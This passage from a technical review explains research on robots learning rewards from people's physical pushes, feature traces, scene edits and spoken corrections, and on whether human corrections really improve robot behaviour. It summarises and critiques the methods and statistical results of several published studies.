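*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account of the method and its experiments. Twelve people each made single corrections to a seven-joint arm carrying a cup, to change its height, its tilt or its distance from them. The researchers then had the robot interpret the recorded pushes with different sets of features in its model. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (*p* = 0.0017). When it didn't, the pushes still changed the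 included features enough for the robot to learn something wrong.

Another 12 people corrected the robot while it was learning. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot represented the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Everyone tried both the ordinary and the cautious update without being told how they worked. The table compares the cautious update with the ordinary one.

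| Measure | Robot knew the feature | Feature was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (*p* = 0.9991) | Lower (*p* = 0.001) |
| Total distance the weights moved | No significant difference (*p* = 0.158) | Shorter (*p* = 0.0025) |

The cautious robot avoided much of the unintended learning, and participants rated it better for not changing things that were already right (*p* = 0.0046). But they didn't think it completed the tasks better or understood them better. With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a small disadvantage to caution when the robot does represent the feature.

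The ratings reflect the method's main limitation. The robot learns to ignore a push, but it doesn't learn what the person meant by it. If someone pushes the cup away from their body, the cautious robot yields and then returns to its old path, much as robot arms did before engineers treated pushes as information. That is better than learning to stay close to the table, but the person has to push again next time.

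### When the wrong feature fits

Wasted effort in a correction helps reveal a missing feature only if that feature calls for a different push from the features the robot already knows. For example, someone might push the arm straight down because it blocks their view of the television. If the robot knows about table height but not the view, the push seems efficient, and the robot confidently learns to stay near the table. It may behave well until it works in a room where the table and the television are in different places.

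Bobu and colleagues found a similar problem with full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a distance the robot didn't measure. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. From another, some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Its confidence fell when it considered all 12 demonstrations together, because the other paths didn't avoid the laptop.

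The robot also made the opposite mistake. When people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, it often had low confidence in its interpretation, even though it represented that feature. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the highest-scoring path dropped to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt, though all 12 together gave the right weights.

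The robot can't tell whether its features are incomplete or its model of people is wrong, since both make the person's behaviour look inefficient. Giving it a richer set of possible rewards makes missing features harder to detect, because some wrong reward will probably fit any single correction. The robot then needs many varied corrections to rule out every wrong reward.

A feature can also be on the list but inaccurate. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the robot diagnose the problem when its features explain a push poorly. If the robot learned a feature that doesn't work in a new setting, it trains on altered copies of its existing data. If the feature is missing, it asks the person for new data. *Robots That Know What to Ask* addresses cases where the robot has the right feature but the person's teaching neglected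 it.

### Teaching a missing feature

Once a robot knows that something is missing, it could ask for full demonstrations and train a neural network on them, but demonstrations mix information about what matters with information about how much it matters compared with everything else. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) separate the two. Their method, FERL, is one of the learners in Mehta and Losey's comparison.

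When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for feature traces. The person gives each trace by moving the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach the robot to avoid a laptop, for example, they start with the robot's hand above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in different directions and from different heights. The traces include bad positions that a good demonstration would never visit, so the robot also learns how strong the feature is there.

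The person doesn't have to put numbers on anything. The robot assumes only that each state along a trace has at least as much of the feature as the states after it. A neural network φ gives every state a value, and the probability that state *s* has more of the feature than state *s*′ is

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Training raises this probability for every pair in which *s* came first. A trace with 30 recorded states provides 435 such pairs, so ten traces provide 4,350.

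The ordering rule alone would allow one trace to fall from 0.9 to 0.8 and another from 0.2 to 0.1. A second part of the training therefore pushes the starts of all traces towards the same high value and the ends towards the same low value. If a trace can't start or finish at an extreme, the person can rate its endpoints.

The robot adds the trained feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then returns to the push it couldn't explain, calculates how the push changed the new feature, and updates the weight in the usual way. This lets the robot learn something useful from the original correction, which it could not do with the cautious update alone.

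### How well people taught features

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), someone familiar with the algorithm taught a real seven-joint arm six features, including height above the table, keeping a cup upright and staying away from a person. The researchers checked each learned feature at 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. They report that four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The robot learned only a rough version of the hardest feature, which penalised positions above two objects and, to a lesser extent, between them.

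The network sometimes used accidental patterns in its inputs, so the researchers trained it on either positions or orientations instead of both. An automatic test chose correctly between the two about 85 per cent of the time.

The researchers then compared FERL with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third. Both learners could use those two features, and the demonstrations contained more recorded states than the traces. FERL's rewards were closer to the true ones (*p* < 0.0001), and its planned paths were better (*p* = 0.0001).

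Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, giving ten traces for each. Their features were much more accurate than untrained networks and did not differ significantly in accuracy from features taught by experts (*p* = 0.096). When the robot combined one of these features with known ones, using an expert's corrections, it still learned a better reward than the demonstration learner did from expert data on the real arm. But when the robot built the whole reward from several features taught by these participants, FERL had no reliable advantage. One imperfect feature among accurate ones seems to harm the learned reward less than several imperfect features do.

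These participants all knew which feature they were teaching. Someone who has just pushed a robot away may know only that something felt wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person might not know how to teach a feature as abstract as comfort. A language model could suggest the missing feature instead, as in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024).

The results also don't show how often the robot would ask for traces unnecessarily. A clumsy push about a known feature can look like one that the robot's features don't explain well, and the person would then have to do a lot of extra work to provide ten traces. A false alarm does less harm with the cautious update, which only ignores one push, so a robot that asks for traces should probably require stronger evidence that a feature is missing.

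### Moving the objects instead of the arm

Feature traces can be ambiguous in the same way as pushes. If a cup stands beside the laptop, a trace that moves the arm away from one usually moves it away from the other too. People also can't express some preferences by moving the arm, such as keeping a cup that is on the table away from a laptop.

The scene edits that Ngui and colleagues use can help with both problems, because the person moves the objects while the arm's motion stays fixed. The robot and objects are virtual, shown in extended reality, so a person can safely put a laptop under the arm or swap an empty cup for a full one.

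The learning method, FERRET, trains on the order of states along a trace as FERL does, but it can use traces in which an object moves instead of the arm. In its relational model, the robot describes each object *o* by a list *r*ₒ. The list includes the hand's position relative to the object, the object's type, and properties such as whether it is open or fragile. One network *g* scores every object, and the feature combines the scores:

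$$\phi = \text{softplus}\Bigl(\tau \log \sum_o e^{\,g(r_o)/\tau}\Bigr)$$

The part in brackets is close to the highest score of any object. With τ at 0.5, as in the experiments, scores of 2 and 0 combine to about 2.01. The softplus function keeps the result positive, and the method then rescales it to between 0 and 1.

Because the network receives relative positions, moving the laptop 10 centimetres left changes the hand's position relative to the laptop just as moving the hand 10 centimetres right would. But moving the laptop doesn't change the hand's position relative to the cup, so if the feature gets weaker as the laptop moves, the cup can't be the reason.

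Ngui and colleagues compared this model with FERL and with two graph models, which also represent relations between objects.

| Scene and what moved | FERL | Relational model | Graph models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop alone, arm moved | Learned the feature | Learned the feature | Learned it, one needing more traces |
| Laptop alone, laptop moved | Found only small areas above the laptop | Learned the feature | Marked too wide an area |
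| Laptop beside a cup, arm moved | Did not identify the laptop | Did not identify the laptop | Did not identify the laptop |
| Laptop beside a cup, laptop moved | Did not identify the laptop | Came close to the true feature | Marked too wide an area |

The third and fourth rows are the main evidence for scene edits. FERL's failure with them is less informative because its inputs contained too little information about the objects.

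Fixing the motion still leaves some ambiguity. Moving the laptop out from under the arm also moves it away from the cup, so the person might have wanted those two objects further apart. The relational model compares objects only with the hand, so it can't wrongly infer that preference, but it also couldn't learn it if the person had it. The graph models can represent relations between objects, and Ngui and colleagues suggest that this flexibility may make them less robust.

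The graph models did better when the laptop mattered only if the arm was carrying an open cup. The researchers moved the arm, carrying an open cup, away from the laptop, then added closed-cup traces that expressed no preference. Both graph models came close to zero error for the closed cup. FERL learned the same feature for both cups because it had no input for whether a cup was open.

The researchers repeated each test with five random seeds, using only traces they made themselves. They plan a user study on how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

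The experiments also tested only whether the robot could learn the feature, not whether it could learn how much weight to give it. Ngui and colleagues hope to learn that weight from edits that stop exactly where the motion becomes acceptable. The robot would then again have to decide whether a person stopped where they wanted to.

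## Corrections in words

When a push stops at 40 centimetres, the robot can't tell whether the person reached the height they wanted. Words can help, because people phrase a target differently from an improvement. Suppose a robot carries a mug 60 centimetres above the table and the person says one of the following:

| What the person says | What the robot may conclude | What it still doesn't know |
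|---|---|---|
| "Lower" | Some lower height would be better | How much lower |
| "Ten centimetres above the table" | The best height is about 10 centimetres | How well the person judged the distance |
| "Not over the laptop" | Every path across the laptop is unacceptable | Which of the other paths is best |

"Lower" gives a direction relative to what the robot is doing now, but not an amount. Suppose the robot is at 60 centimetres and every height from 0 to 100 was equally likely before the person spoke. The ideal must now be below 60, so the robot moves to 30, the average of the heights still possible. A push down to 40, read as an improvement, would have been slightly more informative because it would have ruled out everything above 50. But speaking takes little effort. If the ideal is 20, the person says "lower" again at 30, "higher" at 15 and "lower" at 22.5, and the robot reaches 18.75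 after four words. Each word narrows the range much as a directional push does, with the same risk if a word is wrong.

A robot that takes "lower" to mean "as low as possible" will drag the mug along the table. This mistake is easy to make with a weighted sum of features. Suppose the robot's other features give a penalty of 0.01(*h* − 60)² for carrying the mug at a height of *h* centimetres, and each centimetre of lowering adds *a* to the reward. The robot can infer from the word "lower" only that *a* is positive, but the best height is 60 − 50*a*, which is 20 if *a* is 0.8 and 0 if *a* is 1.2.

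A target of 10 centimetres needs a different feature, the distance from 10 centimetres, because no weight on height alone can make 10 better than both 5 and 15. If the robot also treats the number as exact, someone who wants 20 centimetres but misjudges it as 10 will get 10. People may not offer numbers often. In *Robots Ask the Way* (2026), 20 people gave a robot directions about where someone had gone, and they tended to leave out exact distances and orientations.

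A robot can break a constraint if it treats it as an ordinary penalty. If the penalty is 5 for crossing the laptop and 1 for every extra 10 centimetres of path, the robot will cross the laptop whenever the detour adds more than 50 centimetres. A robot that treats the constraint as a strict rule never crosses the laptop, but it may have no path left. Neither robot learns whether passing 2 centimetres to the side is acceptable.

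### Sentences as directions of improvement

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns from comparisons such as "move farther from the stove". *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to choose which trajectories to show people.

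The robot first has to learn what the sentences mean. Each training example contains two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A. "Move faster" can describe B whether or not anyone would want the robot to speed up. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, *z*, and a language model turns the sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. Training raises the value of

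$$\sigma\bigl(\psi\cdot(z_B - z_A)\bigr)$$

so that the sentence points in the direction from A to B. On new examples from two simulated arm tasks, sentences pointed the right way 84.9 and 82.9 per cent of the time.

The simplest use of this shared space is to improve one trajectory. After each sentence, the robot searches its stored trajectories for the *z*′ with the highest score:

$$\frac{\psi\cdot(z' - z)}{|z'|\,|z|}$$

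This formula doesn't divide by the size of the change, so among trajectories with lists of similar length, a bigger change in the named direction scores higher. The robot therefore treats "lower" almost as "as low as possible". With stored heights of 0, 20, 40 and 60 centimetres, "lower" could send the mug from 60 to 0, and "higher" could then send it back to 60.

In simulation, 15 rounds of corrections in words improved the trajectories but did not reach the best ones. Hirota and colleagues explain that each round is independent of the earlier ones, so the robot can cycle between good trajectories. The scoring rule may also contribute.

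The other use is to learn a reward from everything the person has said. The robot adds the sentence to the trajectory to get an imagined trajectory, *z* + ψ, and trains a reward network *r* on two comparisons:

$$r(z+\psi) > r(z) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(z+\psi) > r(z+\psi')$$

The first treats the correction as an improvement. The second compares the sentence with others the person could have said, ψ′, and assumes they named the most helpful change. Suppose lowering the mug is worth 2 to someone and slowing it down is worth 1. The usual choice formula gives an 88 per cent chance that they prefer lowering the mug to leaving the motion unchanged, and a 73 per cent chance that they prefer lowering it to slowing it down.

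Using both comparisons worked better in simulation than using either alone. But the simulated people tended to name the feature where a correction would gain the most, as the second comparison assumes. A real person might mention height because it's easy to put into words, or never think about speed.

The size of the correction is a problem here too. Training keeps every sentence's list close to a length of 1, so "a little lower" and "much lower" produce steps of about the same size. Training also keeps the trajectories' lists no longer than about 1, so each step is large by comparison. Someone who says "lower" when the mug is 5 centimetres too high may therefore teach the robot to prefer an imagined trajectory that is far too low.

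To choose the next trajectory to show, Hirota and colleagues look for one where the robot is unsure what the person will say but the person would be sure. If *l* is the sentence, *Q* is the trajectory and ξ is a possible reward, they maximise

$$H(l\mid Q) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(l\mid Q,\xi)\bigr]$$

where *H* measures uncertainty. Suppose two rewards are equally likely. If a person with either one would say "lower", the answer is worth nothing. If one would certainly say "lower" and the other "slower", it's worth one bit, the most that two possibilities allow.

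Ten people took part in each of three studies with a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without hitting a pan. In the second study, they gave 20 typed sentences and 20 choices between pairs of trajectories. Sentences scored 23.9 per cent higher than choices on average in the questionnaire, and each took 11.3 per cent less time because people had only one trajectory to watch. Ratings of the learned behaviour also improved significantly faster with sentences (*p* < 0.05). However, eight people found choosing convenient, while six found writing convenient.

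In the third study, actively choosing which trajectories to show raised questionnaire scores by 8.31 per cent over showing them at random, but the learned behaviour was not significantly better. The robot showed 20 of only 32 available trajectories, so it had few alternatives to choose from. The method handles just one feature per sentence, and Hirota and colleagues leave sentences like "Be careful around that stove" to future work.

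### Repeating small steps

Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, avoid guessing the amount from one cue. A trainer looks at an action and indicates "more to the left", "more to the right" or that it's already fine. The robot trains a network *f* to predict these answers, using a fixed step size for left and right and zero for fine. It then corrects its own actions:

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + f(s, a_k)$$

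Here *s* is the situation and *a*ₖ is the action after *k* corrections. The robot stops when the changes become very small or when it reaches the maximum number of changes. "Lower" can't come to mean "as low as possible", because the trainer also labels actions that need no change. The designer still has to choose the step size. With steps of 5 centimetres, a mug at 60 centimetres reaches 20 after eight corrections. Steps of 15 would take it past 20 to 15, unless the network learned to make smaller steps near the ideal height.

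The robot practices by reinforcement learning, so it also learns from a task reward, and it uses these corrected actions in every second episode. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 cues cut the training needed by about a third. Getting the same benefit from labels that only marked actions as good or bad took five times as many labels, and demonstrations did no better than cues. For a walking robot that had to reach a goal, 350 to 500 cues were enough, but 50 to 100 demonstrations were also enough. Programs supplied the cues in these comparisons. The researchers then gave 500 cues themselves in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy guided a real robot through several obstacle courses.

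Cues also worked for local repairs to a finished policy. When Schiavi and colleagues rotated the walking robot's distance sensor by 15 degrees, its success rate fell from 93 to 72 per cent, and 500 cues raised it to 82. Other cues increased how often the robot passed obstacles on a preferred side from 48 to 96 per cent of the time.

In a very different building, the original policy succeeded 68 per cent of the time. Cues reduced that to 61 per cent when the robot could change direction freely, and collisions rose from 4 to 21 per cent. A path-planning program with the same freedom reached 93 per cent, so better actions were available, but the network trained on small steps didn't produce them.

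### What one sentence can repair

A vision-language-action policy is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When it fails, a person watching can often say in one sentence what went wrong. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, tested how much such a sentence helps a frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change. For two policies, they first sorted the failed instructions by what had gone wrong.

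| What went wrong | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| It misunderstood a phrase such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| It picked the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| It found the right object but moved too far, too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| It finished one step and abandoned the next | 5% | 7% |

They argue that a sentence can correct only the errors in amount listed in the third row. Their method turns "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a short downward movement and adds it to the policy's own actions. Unlike "lower" alone, this instruction gives a rough amount. "Slightly" means 30 to 50 per cent of the controller's largest step, "more" means 50 to 80 per cent, and "much" means 80 to 100 per cent. The researchers set these ranges after a few trials.

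In simulation, repeating failed runs with the correction turned 65 of 139 failures into successes on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones. The researchers also tested a real arm after moving its base, giving one sentence of correction for each failing set of ten trials. Successes rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two tests with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 with new ones. Attempts to fold a shirt and stack boxes, which take several steps, failed every time with or without a correction.

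The real arm received its correction on every trial, which is a fairer test than retrying only the failures. When Kwon and colleagues replayed one simulated correction on all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, five of the nine failures became successes, but eight of the 41 successes became failures. The correction described a mistake the policy made only some of the time. They also did not compare corrections with simply trying again, so some of the improvements in simulation may have been luck.

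GPT-5 mini watched the same failures and wrote corrections in the same form, but none worked in up to ten attempts. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the person contributed a sense of how large the error was and when it happened. But the human corrections came from the researchers, who knew how the system would interpret them. GPT-5 mini is also a small, older model, and the researchers gave it only a simple prompt.

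Corrections in words can fix only some mistakes, partly because they are turned into movements, and a downward nudge cannot express "the other bowl". *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) changes the policy's instruction instead. It tries wordings close to a description of what the robot is doing and measures how much each improves on the original instruction. It then trains a model to choose wordings and to keep the original instruction in unfamiliar situations.

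### Saying which feature the person meant

A push that lowers a mug and tilts it becomes much clearer if the person also says "lower". In the full version of QuickLAP, Abi Nader and colleagues have the language model that picks out the relevant features also suggest how much each weight should change, μ, and how confident it is. The new weight is

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i + \frac{s_i\,\Delta\phi_i + \mu_i}{s_i/v_i + 1}$$

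where Δφ is the feature change from the push. The variance *v* is large for features the words refer to and tiny for the others, and *s* shrinks as the language model's confidence grows. Suppose a push changes a feature by 0.3, the language model suggests a change of 1.5, and *v* is 1. With the method's scale set to 1, the weight rises by about 0.37 at a confidence of 0.2, by 0.90 at 0.5 and by 1.49 at 0.9. Without words, it would rise by 0.3.

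The suggested change can be at most five times the feature change from the push, so if the push doesn't change a feature, the words can't change its weight.

The suggested amounts helped much more than the choice of features did. They reduced the error in the weights from 0.30 to 0.08 in the scene with a cone and a puddle, and from 0.100 to 0.044 on the robot arm. The benefit was smaller on a busier road, where the error fell from 0.42 to 0.35.

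These gains may be surprising, since "stay away" doesn't specify an amount. The language model has to supply one using general information about people, and the simulated person in these tests had ordinary preferences, such as caring much more about cones than puddles. Someone with unusual preferences would be a harder test.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair words with full demonstrations instead of pushes. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks which of 19 measurements of the scene matter. During training, the robot adds random noise to each of the others and penalises any resulting change in the reward:

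$$\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\bigl|r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\bigr|$$

Here *m*ⱼ is 1 if measurement *j* matters and 0 if it doesn't, and *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is the scene with noise added to that measurement. The reward network learns to ignore irrelevant measurements but can still use one that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant. Deleting the measurements marked as irrelevant worked well when the marks were perfect but poorly when they came from the language model.

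A method that used the instruction only as an input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well as Masked IRL. Masked IRL's regret was 44.8 per cent lower than that method's on demonstrations that two experts gave on a real robot arm, and 59.4 per cent lower when the marks were perfect.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* goes further and uses words to change the list of features. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", its method, FLEX, can add distance from the laptop as a feature, generalise that to distance from electronics, and mask a feature about a bowl that no longer matters. Demonstrations then set the weights. This could supply the missing features discussed in the previous section.

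In seven simulated tests that called for different edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that asked a language model to rewrite the whole list at once ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. FLEX's separate edits were wrong in 8.6 per cent of trials for adding, 5.7 per cent for generalising and 3.8 per cent for masking.

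Twelve people then typed five corrections in a row for each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than the add-only method (*p* = 0.006) and one that could only mask features (*p* = 0.031), but not significantly easier to use. The researchers had assigned the participants sensible preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and acknowledge that FLEX breaks down when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. For example, if someone worries about the laptop only because it's borrowed, FLEX would be wrong to generalise to all electronics.

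FLEX also ignores the amount in "Stay even further away from the laptop". Its example distance features stop rewarding distance beyond a fixed margin, and QuickLAP's features level off similarly. This keeps "stay away" from meaning "as far away as possible", but a designer has to decide in advance how far is enough.

### Whether words remove the ambiguity of a push

*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous commands, which have more than one distinct meaning, from vague ones, which have no clear boundary. "Stay away" is ambiguous about what to avoid and vague about how far away to stay. Naming a feature is a good way to remove the ambiguity of a push, but people don't always name one, and their words often leave the amount of correction vague.

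A push can clarify an incomplete instruction. Hwang and colleagues gave a language model incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" or "Table", along with a demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. By comparing the paths, the model recovered the intended instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. Only one feature mattered in each test, so real requests may be harder to interpret. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the measurements the model marked as relevant were irrelevant.

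Abi Nader and colleagues found the same dependence on context. Without information about what the push had changed, the language model often misinterpreted vague commands and the error rose sharply. With that information, even "Be careful" reduced the average error from 0.51 to 0.28, while "Steer clear of the cone" reduced it to 0.17.

In simulations, a version that used the push only as context for the language model did about as well as the full method. With 15 non-experts who steered and talked to a simulated car, the full method had significantly lower error than either that version (*p* = 0.015) or learning from steering alone (*p* = 0.040). Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which matched none of the car's features. One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. So each kind of correction made up for mistakes in the other, but participants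 didn't find using both significantly easier. Processing the words took roughly three to six seconds, which is slow for a robot that is still moving.

Sometimes the robot should respond to a correction with a question. Under the rules in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot that hears "This doesn't feel good" changes nothing and asks a short, open question, without suggesting that speed or force might be the problem. If it hears "a little more" with no clear target, it adjusts whatever it changed last.

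A person could also use words to tell the robot how to interpret a push. If they let go at 40 centimetres and say "there", they have given a target. If they say "keep going" instead, the push was an improvement but an incomplete one. None of these systems interprets a push this way, though CueLearner comes close with its label for an action that is already fine. QuickLAP's language model estimates which features matter and how much their weights should change, but not whether the person had finished pushing.

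## Whether people's corrections are in fact improvements

Treating a correction as an improvement assumes only that people make the robot's behaviour better when they correct it. This is still an assumption about people, and in coactive learning the main evidence for it came from students' clicks on web-search results. More recent studies have recorded people supervising robots, and they examine when people step in as well as what they do, because some learning algorithms also treat the absence of a correction as approval.

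### Supervising a good robot and a bad one

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person supervised 64 placements and could take hold of the arm at any time. Half supervised a competent robot, which would have got 75 per cent of its placements right if left alone, and half supervised an incompetent one, which would have got 25 per cent right. When a robot was going to fail, it was equally likely to head for a hole of the wrong colour or to miss the holes altogether.

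The researchers also varied how easily people could tell where the arm was going. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated its direction so that people could identify the target early, while illegible motion headed towards other targets first. Ten people saw each of the six combinations.

Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the robot followed fixed plans, and everyone received the full bonus. Because of this deception, the researchers knew what the robot would have done without each correction, and therefore whether the correction was necessary. The deception also kept the robot's competence constant, whereas a robot that really learned would have improved faster with better teachers.

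Participants never saw their corrections improve the robot, so someone who had corrected the incompetent robot dozens of times might have decided it was pointless. But people missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second (*p* = 0.0095), the opposite of what growing discouragement would produce. The design also can't show whether these corrections would have improved a robot that learned from them.

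Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot, and so to correct its failures later and miss more of them. They expected the incompetent robot to receive most of the needless corrections. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) similarly models people as intervening less often as their trust grows. The results Wang and colleagues reported went in the other direction. The last column of the table divides each difference by the standard deviation within the groups.

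| Measure | Competent robot | Incompetent robot | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% | 1.1 |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 16.1% | 4.4% | 0.7 |
| Path remaining at the correction, predictable motion | 14.2% | 4.6% | 0.8 |

All four differences were significant, with *p* = 0.0171 for the needless corrections and *p* < 0.0001 for the rest. Legibility had no significant effect on how well people predicted success or failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and intervene at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

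The direction of the first two results is less certain than the *p*-values indicate, because the published figures conflict. Each person with the incompetent robot saw 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. If people missed 11.3 per cent of the failures, each left about 5.4 uncorrected, alongside at most 16 successes. Failures should then make up roughly a quarter of the uncorrected placements, but the paper gives 4.1 per cent. The two rates also imply about 1,290 corrections of the incompetent robot, but the paper lists 1,411.

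Swapping the labels of the two groups would bring the shares of uncorrected failures close to the published ones, and would mean that people had behaved as predicted. But it would not explain the number of corrections of the competent robot, which should then be about 455, while the paper lists 539. Until someone rechecks the data, it is safer to conclude that people left between 3 and 11 per cent of failures uncorrected and interrupted between 2 and 10 per cent of successes.

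A needless correction usually does little harm if it ends at the right hole, because it still shows where the shape belongs. A missed failure is worse, because all the lost reward counts towards the coactive learning bound, as it does when people leave a small error alone. A robot that takes the lack of a correction as approval will also learn that the failure was correct.

The study also tested whether people trade precision against effort, as many models of physical corrections assume. Wang and colleagues measured effort by the torque people applied during the first correction in each trial, and precision by how close the gripper ended to the correct position and angle. Effort and precision were positively correlated in all six groups, which they take as support for the assumption. But the rank correlations ranged only from 0.01 to 0.18, and four are too small to distinguish from zero in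 groups of that size.

This was a fairly weak test of how effort affects corrections. The arm was designed to follow a push easily, so pushing it all the way took little effort. It also moved to the nearest target by itself after the person let go, so stopping a little short made little difference. The trade-off between effort and accuracy might be stronger with an arm that resists like a spring.

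### What the moment of intervention adds

Two later papers use what appears to be an extended version of this data set, with 120 people and 3,585 corrections. People often stepped in late, and only 6.5 per cent of the corrections came before the robot had completed 70 per cent of its path.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* tests whether that moment can help a robot identify the right hole. A neural network first learns how likely a person is to have intervened by each moment, given the robot's motion and a possible goal. If the arm is heading straight for the red hole, an early correction is more likely when the goal is blue. The robot then combines this with where the push starts and which way it goes:

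$$P(g) \ \propto\ P(t_c \mid g)^{w}\ P(x \mid g)^{1-w}$$

Here *g* is a possible goal, *t*_c is the moment of the correction and *x* is the information about its position and direction. The weight *w* was 0.8, so timing counted much more than position.

For corrections in the first 90 per cent of the path, the combination located the goal more accurately than either source alone. When the researchers included later corrections, it was less accurate than position alone. It also gave no improvement once the robot had the location where the person let go.

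The fixed weight may explain part of this. Suppose the release point makes the blue hole 100 times as likely as the red one. Raising 100 to the power of 0.2 reduces that to about 2.5. If the timing makes red four times as likely, raising 4 to the power of 0.8 gives about 3, so the robot chooses red. The researchers picked the weight using information from the start of corrections, then kept it for the release point. A smaller weight on the timing might have helped slightly, but there was little left to gain because people usually let go very close to the goal.

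That last observation supports reading a correction as a demonstration, at least for this task. People stopped at the hole, which marked the end of the movement, but there is no such marker when choosing how high to hold a mug above a table.

The timing model predicted corrections better when the researchers left out the robot's distance from the goal and kept the direction and efficiency of its motion. People seem to have paid more attention to whether the arm was moving as they expected than to how far it still had to go.

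### Comparing moments instead of whole paths

Wang and Fitzgerald took their comparisons from the same kind of recording. If *V* is the value the robot learns for each moment of its motion, relative to a possible goal, the comparisons after and before the push are:

$$V(\text{corrected}_j) > V(\text{planned}_j), \quad j = 1,\dots,30 \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) \ \text{ before the push}$$

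Both allow for errors. If two moments differ in value by 0.1, the model gives an 84 per cent chance that the person prefers the better one.

The learner used 876 corrections, about a quarter of the total, because the researchers left out those in the last tenth of the path. They tested the learned values in two ways. To infer the goal, the robot scored every point on a one-centimetre grid by how well the preference pairs would fit if the goal were there. The researchers then measured the divergence between the result and a narrow bell curve around the true goal, with zero meaning a perfect match. To forecast a correction, a second network took the last ten seconds of values as input and predicted the time until the person intervened.

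| Preference pairs used | Divergence from the true goal | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path against planned path, as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| Corrected path against planned path, at 30 points | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Each moment before the push against the next | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |

The comparisons after the push were best for finding the goal, and those before it were best for forecasting corrections. A model that used both did well on each test, though not significantly better than the best single source. Its results were similar for people whose corrections it had not been trained on. The forecasting test included only runs in which someone intervened, so it did not measure how well the model predicts whether a correction will come at all, only when.

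The large gap between 0.703 and 0.073 depends on using a neural network for the values. With a weighted sum of features, which most of the earlier work on pushes used, the divergence was 1.704 for whole paths and 1.574 for separate moments. Splitting a correction into moments would therefore have helped a simpler learner only slightly.

Comparing the paths moment by moment also requires a stronger assumption, that the corrected path is better at every matching point and not just overall. This is plausible when someone moves a shape to another hole. It would be wrong for the grocery bag, which a person had to squeeze for a while to get round an obstacle.

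Neither test checks whether the corrected path was better. The network learns from the true goals during training, and nothing fixes in advance what it should value. If everyone had pushed the shapes away from the correct holes, it could have learned to value distance from the goal and still inferred where the goal was. A low divergence shows that people's corrections relate to the goal in a regular way. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not use the learned values to control a robot, so it is unknown whether those values would lead to better behaviour or fewer corrections.

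### Takeovers that come too late

A late correction can be an improvement and still teach the robot very little, as when a driver brakes just before a collision. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured how much such delays hurt policy learning.

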